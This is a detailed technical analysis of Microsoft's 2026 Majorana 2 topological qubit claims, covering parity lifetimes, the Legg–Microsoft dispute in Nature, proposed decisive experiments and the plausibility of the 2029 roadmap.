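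$$g = r n^2, \qquad n = \sqrt{g/r},$$

where $r$ measures how readily they recombine. If the rate of parity flips is proportional to $n$, a lifetime 1,770 times longer requires $g/r$ to fall by a factor of about three million. If most quasiparticles instead disappear one at a time, for example by getting stuck in some other part of the metal, the density is proportional to $g$ and a much smaller change is enough. The team did not measure the two contributions separately or report the density of quasiparticles in the lead device.

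In the company's blog post, Nayak instead attributed the longer lifetime to the larger topological gap. At 50 millikelvin, raising that gap from 30 to 70 µeV should reduce thermal disturbances by a factor of about 10,000, more than enough to account for the improvement. But the team had already concluded that stray quasiparticles, not heat, limited the Z lifetime in aluminum. These quasiparticles arrive with much more energy than the topological gap, so they can drop into the wire's zero-energy state whether the gap is 30 or 70 µeV. The technical paper states that a large topological gap suppresses thermal excitations but doesn't protect against quasiparticles far from equilibrium.

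Heating the device would help to decide between the two explanations. Between 50 and 100 millikelvin, thermal excitations across a 70 µeV gap should increase more than 3,000-fold, while the number of pairs broken by stray radiation should hardly change. Putting aluminum on the new semiconductor layers would also help, because the team changed the superconductor, the substrate and the well at the same time. The paper includes neither test, so its explanation rests on the known properties of the two metals, which make it more convincing than the alternative.

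If the paper's explanation is right, an ordinary lead wire without Majorana zero modes should benefit in much the same way. The paper cites work by Mannila and colleagues (2022) on an ordinary superconductor that stayed free of quasiparticles for seconds. The 22-second lifetime is therefore strong evidence for the value of lead but weak evidence of topological protection. Microsoft Quantum nevertheless presents the result as confirming "a central premise of topological quantum computing", that a larger "excitation gap" reduces errors. That phrase does not distinguish the superconducting gap, which explains the result, from the topological gap, which the premise concerns.

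Parity can also survive an event that destroys the quantum information. Huang (2026), in *Parity-Resolved Many-Body Kinetics of a Topological Qubit under Nonequilibrium Phonon Pulses*, simulated a burst of phonons from ionizing radiation passing through a pair of Majorana wires. If none of the quasiparticles escaped, they recombined in about 130 nanoseconds on average, and the Majorana state of each wire returned to its original occupation. But the phonons exchanged during this process could carry information about the qubit's state, which permanently damaged its phase. In wires with mirror symmetry, the fraction of coherence lost per wire was 75% to 100% of the probability that the burst had excited the wire. Microsoft's recording used 200-millisecond averages, so it could not have detected an event this short.

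Huang also found that two ways of tuning a wire to the same gap could leave it with different sensitivities to phonons, so the size of the gap alone doesn't determine how well a wire resists radiation. These results were calculated for wires with properties like those of indium arsenide, not measured on Microsoft's chip.

### The X lifetime

If the unpublished X lifetime of about 180 microseconds that Stanescu and Tewari cite is correct, the change of materials improved one of the two lifetimes much more than the other.

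| | Aluminum | Lead | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting gap | 300 µeV | 1,300 µeV | 4.3 times |
| Topological gap | 30 µeV | 70 µeV | 2.3 times |
| Z lifetime | 12.4 milliseconds | 22 seconds | 1,770 times |
| X lifetime | 14.5 microseconds | about 180 microseconds (unpublished) | 12 times |

Microsoft attributed the short X lifetime in aluminum to overlap between the Majorana modes. Lead can reduce that overlap only indirectly, by enlarging the topological gap.

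The technical paper contains a mistake about this relationship. It states that the X lifetime, $\tau_X$, "scales as" $E_M^2$, which would mean that a smaller splitting shortens the lifetime. Three sentences later, it states that suppressing $E_M$ dramatically extends $\tau_X$. Microsoft's earlier paper on the aluminum tetron, which the first sentence cites, has the correct version. There the rate of flips is proportional to the square of the splitting:

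$$\frac{1}{\tau_X} \propto S\,\frac{E_M^2}{t^2},$$

where $S$ is the strength of the electrical noise and $t$ is the coupling between the dot and the wires. Halving $E_M$ therefore makes the lifetime four times as long. PostQuantum noticed the same contradiction. It is a slip in the wording, and none of the measurements depend on it.

Microsoft Quantum predicted that the X lifetime could be more than ten times longer, and the unpublished figure agrees with that. According to the formula, a twelvefold gain implies that $E_M$ fell by a factor of about 3.5, if the noise and coupling stayed the same. That is a small reduction for a quantity that should fall exponentially. If the tetron's 3.5-micrometer wires were perfectly clean and had a coherence length of 0.1 micrometers, they would be 35 coherence lengths long, and the overlap would be negligible.

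Stanescu and Tewari think disorder is the likely reason for the difference, since it can increase the relevant lengths until they are comparable to the length of the device. They think such wires might still meet a working definition of the topological phase but have little of the protection that makes the phase useful.

The remaining overlap is a bigger problem when the qubit is idle. With a splitting of 0.1 µeV in each wire, an X state rotates by about one radian in 3 nanoseconds. To slow this to one radian per microsecond, each wire's splitting would have to be about 0.0003 µeV, roughly 3,000 times smaller than the radio-frequency method can resolve. The control software could in principle correct for a steady rotation, but not for one that fluctuates unpredictably.

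The splitting may well fluctuate. Laubscher and colleagues point out that Microsoft's model includes noise in the readout dot but not in the splitting. A wire can have a small average splitting at one setting and still be sensitive to electrical noise. The splittings of the two wires can also cancel in one state of total parity, even if neither wire is well protected on its own. The team would therefore have to show that a long X lifetime at one carefully chosen setting stays long when the settings change, and that the qubit keeps its phase when the dot is disconnected.

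Stanescu and Tewari propose changing the shape of the qubit instead of waiting for cleaner materials. Their "one-sided" tetron has four parallel wires joined at one end by a superconducting bridge. The bridge makes the modes at the joined ends interact strongly and moves them away from zero energy. The four modes at the free ends store the qubit, and each pair of wires behaves like a single wire folded in half. In their calculations, this design reduced the splitting by up to about a factor of 100 and made the parity lifetime 100 to 1,000 times longer than the X lifetime of the present design.

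Such an improvement would raise 180 microseconds to between 18 and 180 milliseconds, above the 10 milliseconds that Microsoft's roadmap requires. But the calculations used a superconducting gap like aluminum's and modeled half of the proposed device, not a complete qubit with its measurement circuits. Nobody has reported building one.

### What Microsoft did not measure

The technical paper reports no X measurements, no joint measurements on two qubits and no quantum gates, which are operations that change a qubit's state in a controlled way. The team gives a lifetime for only one wire, so readers can't tell whether the other wire of the same tetron, the other three tetrons or a second chip would perform similarly. According to PostQuantum, Nayak told *Science* that the team had unpublished data showing that it could control its qubits and run quantum algorithms. Quantum Computing Report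 (2026) wrote on the day of the announcement that Microsoft was still characterizing the design and expected other measures of performance to improve.

Microsoft's public descriptions went further than the measurement. Nayak's post calls the 20 seconds a "qubit lifetime". The technical paper also equates the measured time with the qubit lifetime, on the grounds that the qubit stores its information in parity. But the shorter of a qubit's Z and X lifetimes sets its limit. Some press coverage went further. The summary of *Microsoft's latest quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) describes the 20 seconds as a claim about "quantum coherence". The experiment did not test coherence, which includes the phase.

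The measured tetron was one of the two connected to ground. Microsoft Quantum expects floating tetrons to keep their parity even longer, because their superconducting islands are smaller and should contain fewer quasiparticles. Bhattacharyya and van Heck also note that adding an electron to a floating island requires a charging energy $U$, which reduces the rate at which electrons tunnel in from the wiring by a factor of $e^{U/k_BT}$, where $k_BT$ is the thermal energy. If $U$ is ten times the thermal energy, the rate falls about 22,000-fold. A large splitting between the qubit's states would gradually undo this protection, because it lowers the energy needed for some of the transitions. The design also needs floating tetrons because a joint measurement on two qubits requires at least one of them to have a charging energy.

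Sources also differ on how many qubits the chip has. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reported 12 in June 2026. The technical paper describes a device with four tetrons, which Nayak's post shows as a "four-qubit array". The paper mentions a 12-qubit array only as an example of how the four-tetron unit could be repeated to form a larger array. Huxiu's figure may come from that example. It could also refer to a larger version of the chip, since the post says only that Microsoft used the four-qubit array to demonstrate the new materials and gives no total for Majorana 2. The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft Reports Advances in Majorana 2 Following Debate Over Last Year's Topological Claims* calls the device in the paper a prototype multi-tetron structure, not a large-scale processor. The published lifetime is for half of one tetron.

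## The dispute over whether the qubits are topological, June 2026 onward

Microsoft and its critics disagree about what kind of state held the parity for those 20 seconds. If it was a pair of Majorana zero modes, longer wires and a larger topological gap should eventually protect the qubit's phase as well as its parity. If it was an Andreev bound state, better materials could keep lengthening the parity lifetime without ever protecting the phase.

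### What each explanation predicts

The non-topological explanation has several versions. One ordinary Andreev bound state could extend along the whole wire and happen to have an energy close to zero. The wire could instead contain quasi-Majorana modes. Or the wire could be so disordered that it has no gap, in which case the jumps in Microsoft's signal might come from a stray quantum dot and be unrelated to parity.

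| Observation | Majorana zero modes | One Andreev state along the wire | Quasi-Majorana modes | Wire without a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two capacitance levels whose separation depends on the flux | Yes | With fine-tuning | With fine-tuning | No, according to Microsoft |
| Radio-frequency test: peaks in the same place for both parities | Yes | Only if the energy is near zero | Yes, at most settings | Yes, at most settings |
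| Radio-frequency test: peaks of the same height and width | Yes | Often not | Yes, at most settings | Yes, at most settings |
| Parity lifetime of many seconds | If stray quasiparticles are rare | If stray quasiparticles are rare | If stray quasiparticles are rare | No |

The shape of the peaks could reveal more than their position. In the model in *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device*, the dot at one end of the wire couples to the nearer half of the wire's state with strength $t$ and to the farther half with strength $\tilde t$. The total coupling is

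$$t_P = t + iP\,\tilde t,$$

where $P$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the parity. Well-separated Majorana modes sit at opposite ends, so $\tilde t$ is almost zero and parity makes no difference. In an ordinary state, both halves can be within reach of the dot. At low temperature, the height of the peak is proportional to $1/|t_P|$ and its width to $|t_P|$. If $\tilde t$ is half as large as $t$ and has the most favorable phase, $|t_P|$ is $1.5t$ for one parity and $0.5t$ for the other. One peak would then be three times as wide as the other and a third as high. A clear difference like that would count heavily against Majorana modes, but equal peaks would exclude only some of the alternatives.

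Microsoft's broader argument is that the ordinary explanations need too many coincidences. In *Microsoft's Majorana Qubit*, a survey of expert opinion, Ivezic (2026) summarizes Nayak's view that each new type of measurement makes those explanations more contrived. Ivezic is a quantum technology consultant who admits to never having trusted the Majorana claims, but calls this a legitimate way to build a case in physics. It amounts to updating the odds after each result:

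$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result, if Majorana modes})}{P(\text{result, if ordinary states})}.$$

A result supports Microsoft's case only if the fraction is well above 1, and searching for good settings can bring it closer to 1. Suppose an ordinary wire imitates Majorana modes at one setting in 10,000. A team that scans a million settings will find about 100 imitations, and its tuning software will select them because they look like Majorana modes. According to Ivezic, Legg compared Microsoft's search to finding an image of Jesus in toast after looking through enough loaves.

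This objection is strongest against results at isolated settings. Microsoft's lead test wire had peaks at both ends over a magnetic field range of more than half a tesla, which is harder to attribute to chance. But quasi-Majorana modes can also persist over a range of settings, so a broad region doesn't rule them out.

### Reactions to Majorana 2

Legg's first objection was to the number of devices. Legg told Scientific American on the day of the announcement that a result that looks amazing in one device may be a random artifact that never appears again. All 324 intervals in Microsoft's recordings come from the same wire, so they don't show whether the result can be reproduced in another. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. The rate could be even lower if the team chose its best wire out of several.

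Quantum Zeitgeist's *Lead Swap Extends Topological Qubit Parity Lifetime 1000×* reports that Legg also said nothing in the data proves the existence of Majorana modes or a topological qubit.

Sergey Frolov, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, objected to Microsoft's track record. Frolov co-authored the 2012 Delft paper that reported possible signs of Majorana modes in a nanowire, and later helped expose the problems in the retracted 2018 paper. In Scientific American, Frolov pointed out that Microsoft's preprint from the previous summer had still not appeared in a journal, and inferred that leading journals had probably rejected it. This is a guess, and slow review is another possible explanation, since *Nature* took almost 13 months to accept Legg's critique of Microsoft. Microsoft's record is a good reason to ask for more data, but it can't show whether the new measurement is right.

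Kartiek Agarwal of Argonne National Laboratory, who is not affiliated with Microsoft, was more positive, calling the new method of probing the two ends of the wire "fantastic progress". Ivezic adds, however, that Agarwal thought it premature to call the result a qubit. The method strengthens Microsoft's case in one respect, because two unconnected local states could not have produced the shifts that the team saw at some settings. But the team saw no such shifts at the settings used for the lifetime measurement.

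Other independent physicists in Ivezic's survey also took intermediate positions. Steven Simon of Oxford would not bet his life on Microsoft's interpretation but thought it "looks pretty good". Sankar Das Sarma, who co-wrote one of the original proposals for these wires, wanted at least another twofold reduction in disorder before feeling confident. The lead chip may have achieved that, though Microsoft's mobility measurements can't confirm it for a working tetron.

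Yuval Boger of QuEra, which builds a competing type of quantum computer, advised waiting for peer review and independent reproduction, according to Live Science's *Microsoft's new quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor*.

Microsoft answered that it had already established the physics. At the press briefing, Jason Zander, the executive vice president in charge of its quantum team, said that Bell Labs could invent the transistor without first proving that electrons exist, whereas Microsoft had needed to prove that Majoranas were real. The comparison also weakens Microsoft's case. The transistor persuaded people by amplifying a signal, and a working qubit could persuade them too, but Microsoft had not published a demonstration of one.

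The unpublished data on qubit control that Nayak mentioned to *Science* would be much more relevant than another parity lifetime, but nobody outside Microsoft can assess it until the company releases it. After the Majorana 1 announcement, Nayak presented unpublished X measurements at a large physics conference in March 2025. Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft's new topological quantum chip* reported that they failed to win over many skeptics. Ivezic recounts that Eun-Ah Kim of Cornell had wanted two distinct levels to "come out screaming" from the data and did not see them.

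Microsoft's preprint that July reported an X lifetime of only 14.5 microseconds, so jumps between two levels would have been hard to see by eye even if they were real. Nayak described that result carefully, writing in a post quoted in The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft Shows Distinct Parity Lifetimes in Topological Qubit Prototype* (2025) that the two measurements correspond to the basic operations of a qubit "when performed in a topological qubit". Critics dispute whether Microsoft's device is a topological qubit.

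### A minute-long parity lifetime in 2015

Parity had already lasted longer than 20 seconds in a device without Majorana modes. *1 minute parity lifetime of a NbTiN Cooper-pair transistor* (van Woerkom, Geresdi and Kouwenhoven, 2015) describes a small island of niobium titanium nitride, a superconductor, with aluminum leads on either side. The device had no semiconductor nanowire in which a topological phase could form. Microsoft partly funded the work.

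Such a transistor carries current without resistance up to a limit, which depends on whether the island holds an even or odd number of electrons. The group repeatedly raised the current slowly and recorded when resistance appeared. If the island started in the parity with the higher limit but flipped during the ramp, resistance appeared early. The share of runs that reached the higher limit therefore fell with the duration $t$ of the ramp as $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the parity lifetime.

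At 12 millikelvin, this method gave a lifetime of 49 seconds. A second method, in which the group selected one parity, waited and checked it again, gave 15 seconds on the same device. A weak magnetic field perpendicular to the chip raised the lifetime to 94 seconds. Van Woerkom and colleagues attributed the increase to vortices, tiny whirlpools of current that formed in the leads and trapped stray quasiparticles.

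The experiment also shows how much a device's surroundings affect its lifetime. A similar transistor without the inner radiation shield and the metal traps for quasiparticles had a lifetime of only 9.5 milliseconds. The better-protected device used the same superconductors and had a lifetime about 5,000 times longer, a larger gain than the 1,770-fold improvement Microsoft got by switching from aluminum to lead.

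Microsoft's result is more impressive in another way, because it kept quasiparticles away in a much stronger magnetic field. Majorana modes need a strong field along the wire, and fields in the plane of the chip shortened the 2015 lifetime. The group reported more than 10 milliseconds in such fields up to 0.15 tesla. Microsoft tuned its lead tetron at 3.8 tesla, about 25 times that strength.

The devices also differ in that an unpaired electron raises the energy of the 2015 island, while the even and odd states of Microsoft's wire have almost the same energy. But the same is true of an Andreev bound state close to zero energy, and a low density of quasiparticles would protect its parity just as well. The 20-second lifetime therefore does little to distinguish the two explanations.

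### The *Nature* exchange of 24 June 2026

Three weeks after the Majorana 2 announcement, *Nature* published a critique by Legg and Microsoft's reply. The exchange concerns the February 2025 paper on aluminum devices, not the lead-based Majorana 2. Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up* mistakenly said the criticized paper was published in the same month as the critique.

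The 2025 paper interpreted jumps in a wire's capacitance signal as changes of parity. Microsoft had used its topological gap protocol to choose the settings for the parity measurement. The paper included maps of the protocol's results but not the underlying conductance data, which Microsoft had placed in a public archive. Legg reanalyzed that data and argues, in *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport* (2026), that it shows no clear superconducting gap. According to Legg, the parity interpretation requires such a gap because low-energy quasiparticles would otherwise disturb the parity.

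#### The omitted result and the coding errors

In one data set, A2, the protocol's result depended on the settings of the barriers at the ends of the wire. At the setting Microsoft published, the protocol found a gap in the region where parity was measured. At another setting, it classified the same region as gapless, and Microsoft left that result out of the paper. Microsoft Quantum replied that the protocol is probabilistic and that its thresholds balance false positives against false negatives, but it did not discuss the omitted result. The barriers control how well the contacts probe the wire, so one bad setting could hide a real gap, but readers still needed to know about the conflict.

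Legg also found two faults in the software. The first affected a calculation that isolates the part of the non-local conductance that changes sign with voltage:

$$G_{\rm anti}(V) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[G(V)-G(-V)\right].$$

The program should have matched each voltage with its opposite, but it matched the first entry in the list with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. In data set A1, the list ran from −66.18 to +63.64 microvolts, so every pair was off by 2.54 microvolts. The second fault was in the plotting code, which highlighted only the largest region that passed the protocol.

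After correcting both, Legg found several passing regions in device B. The parity measurement, at 2.0 tesla, was made in one of the smaller ones. Microsoft Quantum acknowledged the matching error and published corrected maps. It says the correction changes the estimated gap by less than 5 µeV at more than 96% of the points, adds one region in device B and leaves the region of the parity measurement classified as gapped. The single added region is compatible with Legg's finding of several, because the plotting code had hidden some that already passed.

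The errors don't affect the capacitance recordings. They are a bigger problem for the protocol, because when Legg corrected the matching in device B by removing a single voltage value, it changed which parts of the map passed. The press gave the errors more attention than they deserved. As Ivezic argues, the main disagreement is about what the conductance and capacitance data mean.

#### The unexplored regions

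The extra regions matter because a reviewer of the 2025 paper had asked whether there were others "where things didn't work out". Microsoft replied that it had investigated the only region that passed the protocol within the explored range of gate voltage and magnetic field. Legg calls this inaccurate and argues that parity measurements should also have worked in the other regions if Microsoft's interpretation was correct. Testing those regions could have supported or weakened the claim.

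Microsoft Quantum stands by its answer because the other regions lay outside the range it had explored with parity measurements. On that reading, the answer is true but of little use to the reviewer, who wanted to know what happened outside that range. Microsoft had found no second passing region only where it had measured parity. It also said that testing every region was beyond the scope of the study, and that it had repeated the measurement on the same device and on a second one. Those repetitions make a one-off artifact less likely, but they don't replace measurements in the regions it left out.

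#### The conductance data

Legg sees signs of many low-energy states in the raw data. At one barrier setting in A2, the local conductance is high across the whole voltage range and rises above $2e^2/h$. At another, the zero-bias peak at the left end fills almost the entire range, while the one at the right end is barely visible.

Microsoft Quantum replied that it had kept the barriers fairly open to get a stronger signal. With open barriers, a single state can produce a broad feature because an electron entering the wire may return as a hole (the absence of an electron), which increases the current. Microsoft also reported less conductance inside the gap when it made the barriers stronger. Legg had anticipated this defense and objected that the protocol's definition assumes weakly coupled contacts. Barriers open enough to explain the broad features would therefore fall outside the conditions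 for which Microsoft had defined the protocol. Microsoft explained how a gapped wire could produce such data but didn't resolve that problem.

Another difficulty is that the protocol keeps only the part of the non-local conductance that changes sign with voltage and discards any part that stays the same. If the conductance is 0.03 in units of $e^2/h$ at both +20 and −20 microvolts, for example, $G_{\rm anti}$ is zero, and the protocol could report a gap even though current is passing through the wire. Microsoft uses the sign-changing part because it is less sensitive to imperfections in the measurement circuit, and argues that the discarded part can also appear in a gapped wire. Both sides may be right, in which case the protocol's output cannot settle whether these wires had a gap.

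The two sides also disagree about accidental quantum dots. Microsoft had told the reviewers that it detected none, reasoning that dots would typically break a symmetry between positive and negative voltages. Legg points out that the data are asymmetric and that the conductance is sometimes negative, another known sign of quantum dots. Microsoft answered that other effects can produce negative conductance, and that the expected symmetries hold exactly only under ideal conditions. The asymmetry undermines the reason Microsoft gave the reviewers for excluding dots, though it doesn't prove that there were any.

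#### The capacitance signal

In its strongest reply, Microsoft repeats its 2025 argument that the parity measurement is evidence of a gap. In a wire without a gap, many low-energy states would contribute to the capacitance with random phases, and the two clear levels Microsoft observed would blur together. Microsoft Quantum complained that Legg had neither addressed the original paper's checks, such as cutting the loop, nor offered another model that reproduces the signal.

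Legg objects that this reverses the reasoning of the 2025 paper, which used the gap as a condition for interpreting the capacitance signal. Inferring a cause from its effect is legitimate if other causes can't easily produce the same effect, and the signal's dependence on flux is hard to explain with a random charge near the device. But the claim that a gapless wire would blur the signal comes from simulations of particular wires. A stronger test would be to measure parity in regions the protocol classifies as gapless and see whether the two levels disappear.

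Microsoft's position has also shifted. In its 2025 reply to critics, *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)*, Microsoft wrote that the conductance data, as analyzed with the protocol, showed a gap. In 2026 it called those data "consistent with" a gap and said that the protocol had played no part in interpreting the capacitance signal. This makes the errors in the protocol less damaging to the paper, but it also means the paper's argument depends mostly on the capacitance signal.

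Even if Microsoft is right about the gap, that alone would not show that the qubits are topological, because an ordinary superconducting wire can have one too. The reply says that the measurements "strongly indicate a topological origin", a stronger conclusion than the original paper's from the same capacitance data. Legg wrote that the conductance data strongly suggest considering non-topological explanations such as quantum dots, a more restrained conclusion than much of the coverage.

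Critics were harsher in public statements. In the University of St Andrews' *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft's quantum computing claims* (2026), Legg compared the device to a supposed Swiss watch that turned out to contain a "chaotic jumble of mismatched parts". Frolov told Scientific American that the 2025 paper had no scientific value and probably needed to be retracted. His claim goes further than Legg's analysis, which does not directly assess the capacitance signal. Nayak responded that Microsoft stands by its results and that success will mean delivering a scalable quantum computer.

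### Experiments that would decide the matter

The most direct answer to Legg would be to repeat the parity measurement on many wires, in regions that pass the protocol and regions that fail. Microsoft's published map of device B covers fields from 1.4 to 2.8 tesla, but its reported parity measurement used only one field value. The team could choose the new settings in advance and give the recordings to analysts who don't know which regions passed. If the two-level signal appeared equally often in both groups, the protocol would not be selecting what Microsoft thinks it is. If the signal appeared mainly in the passing regions, chance would be a much less convincing explanation.

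Ivezic would also want full X and Z data in a peer-reviewed journal and replication by a group with no connection to Microsoft. Rapidly alternating X and Z measurements would show whether the tetron is a working qubit, but not that it is topological, because a well-controlled ordinary qubit would pass the same test.

Varying the wire length would better distinguish the two explanations. In Microsoft's model, the X lifetime grows exponentially with wire length. If the coherence length is 1 micrometer, lengthening the wires from 2 to 4 micrometers should make the X lifetime about 55 times longer. Quasi-Majorana modes that form near one end need not follow this rule, because the local electric potential determines how much they overlap. Disorder varies from wire to wire, so the experiment would need several tetrons of each length. It would also need measurements with the readout dot disconnected,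 because the phase must survive between readings.

A related test would change a gate voltage near only one end of a wire. The energies of the even and odd states should stay almost equal if the parity belongs to two well-separated modes, whereas the energy of an ordinary state at that end would usually shift. Microsoft would need to show that the energies stay almost equal over a wide range of voltages, because an ordinary state can also be insensitive to the voltage at one setting.

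QuTech (2026), the quantum research institute in Delft, demonstrated a useful check on a simpler device, a minimal Kitaev chain, and reported single-shot parity measurements with parity lifetimes of milliseconds. Such a chain has only two sites and no topological protection, so readable parity alone doesn't make a device topological. The team measured the capacitance through the superconductor and placed an ordinary charge sensor nearby. Near the operating point, the capacitance distinguished even from odd parity, while the charge sensor showed little or no response. Theory predicts this for Majorana-based states, because changing the parity hardly changes the local charge.

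Microsoft could place similar sensors near the ends of a tetron's wires. A clear response to parity would count against well-separated Majorana modes. A lack of response would be weaker evidence for them, since an Andreev bound state can also be electrically neutral at some settings.

The most distinctive test is braiding, in which an experimenter exchanges two Majorana modes or performs a series of parity measurements with the same effect. The resulting operation should depend on the order of the exchanges, not on their timing or strength. A conventional qubit can reach the same final state with calibrated pulses, so one correct result would prove little. The team would have to show that the result stays the same when they vary the timing and voltages, and that the remaining errors shrink as the wires get longer.

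## The 2029 target and DARPA's evaluation, June to December 2026

Microsoft brought its target forward to 2029 without publishing any of these tests. It says the change halves its timeline, but neither Nayak's blog post nor the company's news feature gives the previous target.

### The date before the change

Constellation Research's report on the press briefing where Nayak spoke is the closest to a first-hand source. It gives the old target as 2033, though not in a quotation. Antipov (2026), in *Кубит Шрёдингера против RSA*, also gives 2033 and traces that plan to August 2025. Neowin gives 2035.

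The word "half" fits an earlier target of 2033 better than one of 2035. Moving from 2033 to 2029 cuts the wait by slightly more than half counting from 2026 (seven years to three), and by exactly half counting from 2025 (eight years to four), when Microsoft reportedly held the earlier plan. Moving from 2035 to 2029 would cut the wait from 2026 by two thirds (nine years to three).

The year 2033 is also the target date in DARPA's program, which evaluates whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by then. Microsoft was already in that program, so it may have taken its old date from DARPA rather than from an engineering estimate. In that case, some of the four years may have been slack in the old schedule rather than work that the new chip made unnecessary.

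Microsoft's dates may refer to different machines. In February 2025, the company promised a fault-tolerant prototype, a smaller machine that keeps its errors under control, in "years, not decades". Nayak used the same phrase in June 2026, so the prototype still had no specific date. TwinMind's AI-written summary of remarks by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, lists the early 2025 target for a fault-tolerant computer as 2027 to 2029, though such a summary is weak evidence. If it is accurate and Nadella meant the prototype, Microsoft has since promised a larger machine by the end of the same period. If he meant the commercial machine, 2029 was already within the company's range before Majorana 2.

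### Microsoft's plan for the machine

Alam told the BBC, in a story that MyJoyOnline republished, that the 2029 machine will be able to solve "commercially viable, reasonable problems". The story's examples are removing microplastics and finding better fertilizers. Microsoft's news feature mentions health, food supply, sustainability and energy. These are applications, not specific calculations, so they don't determine how many qubits the machine needs or how low its error rate must be.

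Under DARPA's more demanding definition, a quantum computer is useful when the value of its computing exceeds its cost, so a sale alone does not show that a machine is useful. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Atom Computing, which makes qubits from single atoms, sold a quantum computer to the Nordic initiative QuNorth in 2025. DARPA is still testing whether the company's approach can produce a useful one.

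Microsoft wants to put more than a million qubits on a single chip. Nayak ruled out linking several chips or spreading them over several refrigerators. Area is not an obstacle, because each qubit is about a hundredth of a millimeter across and a million of them in a square grid would cover about one square centimeter. Alam says the current chip has 12 qubits, which supports the figure Huxiu reported.

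Microsoft has also given figures between 12 and a million qubits. O'Shea, in *Microsoft: DARPA renewal lends confidence to topological qubits approach*, quotes the company's description of its prototype as having multiple logical qubits made from thousands of physical ones. Alam has given an estimate for Shor's algorithm, a quantum method that would break the widely used RSA and elliptic-curve encryption systems. According to Antipov, Alam said that Microsoft's version of the problem might take 400,000 to 600,000 qubits, compared with 16 million in the company's earlier calculations.

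| Device or machine | Physical qubits |
|---|---|
| Device in the technical paper | 4 |
| Majorana 2, according to Alam | 12 |
| Two logical qubits, at 169 physical qubits each | 338 |
| Fault-tolerant prototype | thousands |
| 1,000 logical qubits, at 169 each | 169,000 |
| Shor's algorithm, Alam's estimate | 400,000 to 600,000 |
| Planned chip | more than 1 million |

The 169 comes from the demonstration device in Microsoft's roadmap. Long calculations would probably need more physical qubits per logical qubit, so 338 and 169,000 are low estimates.

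The new estimate for Shor's algorithm is 27 to 40 times smaller than the old one. A reduction like that could bring a date forward even without better qubits, because a smaller machine is easier to build. But Microsoft was already designing for a million qubits in February 2025, so its stated goal hasn't shrunk since then.

To get from 12 qubits to a million by the end of 2029, Microsoft would have to double the number about every two and a half months. The task is easier than that rate suggests in one respect, since a chip factory can copy a working design many times without going through every size in between. The harder problem is making nearly all the copies work. If each qubit had a 99% chance of working, a grid of 169 would be free of faults only 18% of the time, and a chip with a million would have about 10,000 dead qubits. Error-correcting codes can work around some faults, but they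 require extra qubits. The published lifetime is for one wire, so it is almost no help in estimating what share of qubits would work.

### The stages of the roadmap

Microsoft Quantum's 2025 *Roadmap to fault tolerant quantum computation using topological qubit arrays* sets out four generations of devices.

| Device | What it should demonstrate | Published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One qubit | X and Z readings in rapid alternation, with the error rate of each | X and Z separately on an aluminum tetron; Z alone on a lead one |
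| Two qubits | Joint readings, and operations equivalent to braiding | No joint readings |
| Eight qubits | Error detection that makes an operation on logical qubits more reliable than on physical ones | A chip with eight qubits, but no error-detection data |
| Large array | Error correction, and an operation between two logical qubits | Design only |

The two-qubit device matters because tetrons interact through joint readings. The third device would use eight tetrons to encode fewer logical qubits and discard any run in which a check finds an error. This is easier than correcting errors, but it would still show whether the extra qubits and readings remove more errors than they introduce. TechPowerUp mentions two families of codes for this purpose, Hastings–Haah Floquet codes and ladder codes. Both need only one- and two-qubit readings, which tetrons should support directly.

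In the fourth device, two logical qubits would interact through lattice surgery. The machine would measure the physical qubits along the border between two grids, temporarily joining the grids into one, and then separate them. This would give a joint reading of the two logical qubits.

Microsoft had not finished the first stage when it announced the new date, according to the published record. It may be further along, since Nayak has mentioned unpublished data on qubit control. The company told the BBC that it withholds some details for commercial reasons. When a result is missing from the literature, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the experiment failed, never took place or was withheld.

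The thousandfold increase in parity lifetime leaves more work than its size suggests. The aluminum tetron's Z lifetime was already long enough for the roadmap's one-microsecond readings. Lead makes slower readings practical, but a machine that took 50 microseconds per reading, as the aluminum experiment did, would run about 50 times slower than planned. The X lifetime still has to rise from an unpublished figure of 180 microseconds to 10 milliseconds.

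A rough projection shows that the schedule is tight. If each new generation of chips lengthened the X lifetime twelvefold, as the change to lead apparently did, the next generation would reach about 2 milliseconds and the one after that about 26, so Microsoft would need two more. Majorana 2 came almost 16 months after Majorana 1, and two more generations at that pace would take until early 2029. Less than a year would then remain for error detection, error correction and the million-qubit chip, though Microsoft could do some of that work while it improves the lifetime. The switch from aluminum to lead can also happen only once, so further gains would have to come from something else, such as cleaner materials or a different qubit shape.

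Nadella told the Build audience that Majorana 1 had "proven out the foundational physics" and that Majorana 2 begins the engineering. The 2029 date depends heavily on this being true. Engineers can plan years ahead when they have to make many more of a component they know works, but not reliably when its lifetime is 50 times too short for a reason still in dispute. Paul Stevenson, a physicist at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that the timeline sounded plausible if the research lived up to Microsoft's claims.

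### How much time agents could save

Nayak attributed the shorter timeline to rapid progress "enabled by AI". Microsoft hasn't published how it got from faster work to the new date, so the calculation here is only an illustration.

A schedule follows the same arithmetic as a tuning run in which only some steps get faster. If agents make a share $p$ of the remaining work $s$ times faster, the total time falls to $(1-p)+p/s$ of what it would have been. For this to be one half or less, $p$ must be at least

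$$\frac{1/2}{1-1/s}.$$

| Speedup of the affected work | Share needed to halve the schedule | Share needed to go from seven years to three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100% | impossible |
| 4 times | 67% | 76% |
| 10 times | 56% | 63% |
| 100 times | 51% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 57% |

Once agents speed up their share of the work about tenfold, making them faster hardly helps. The size of that share matters much more, and it has to be at least half.

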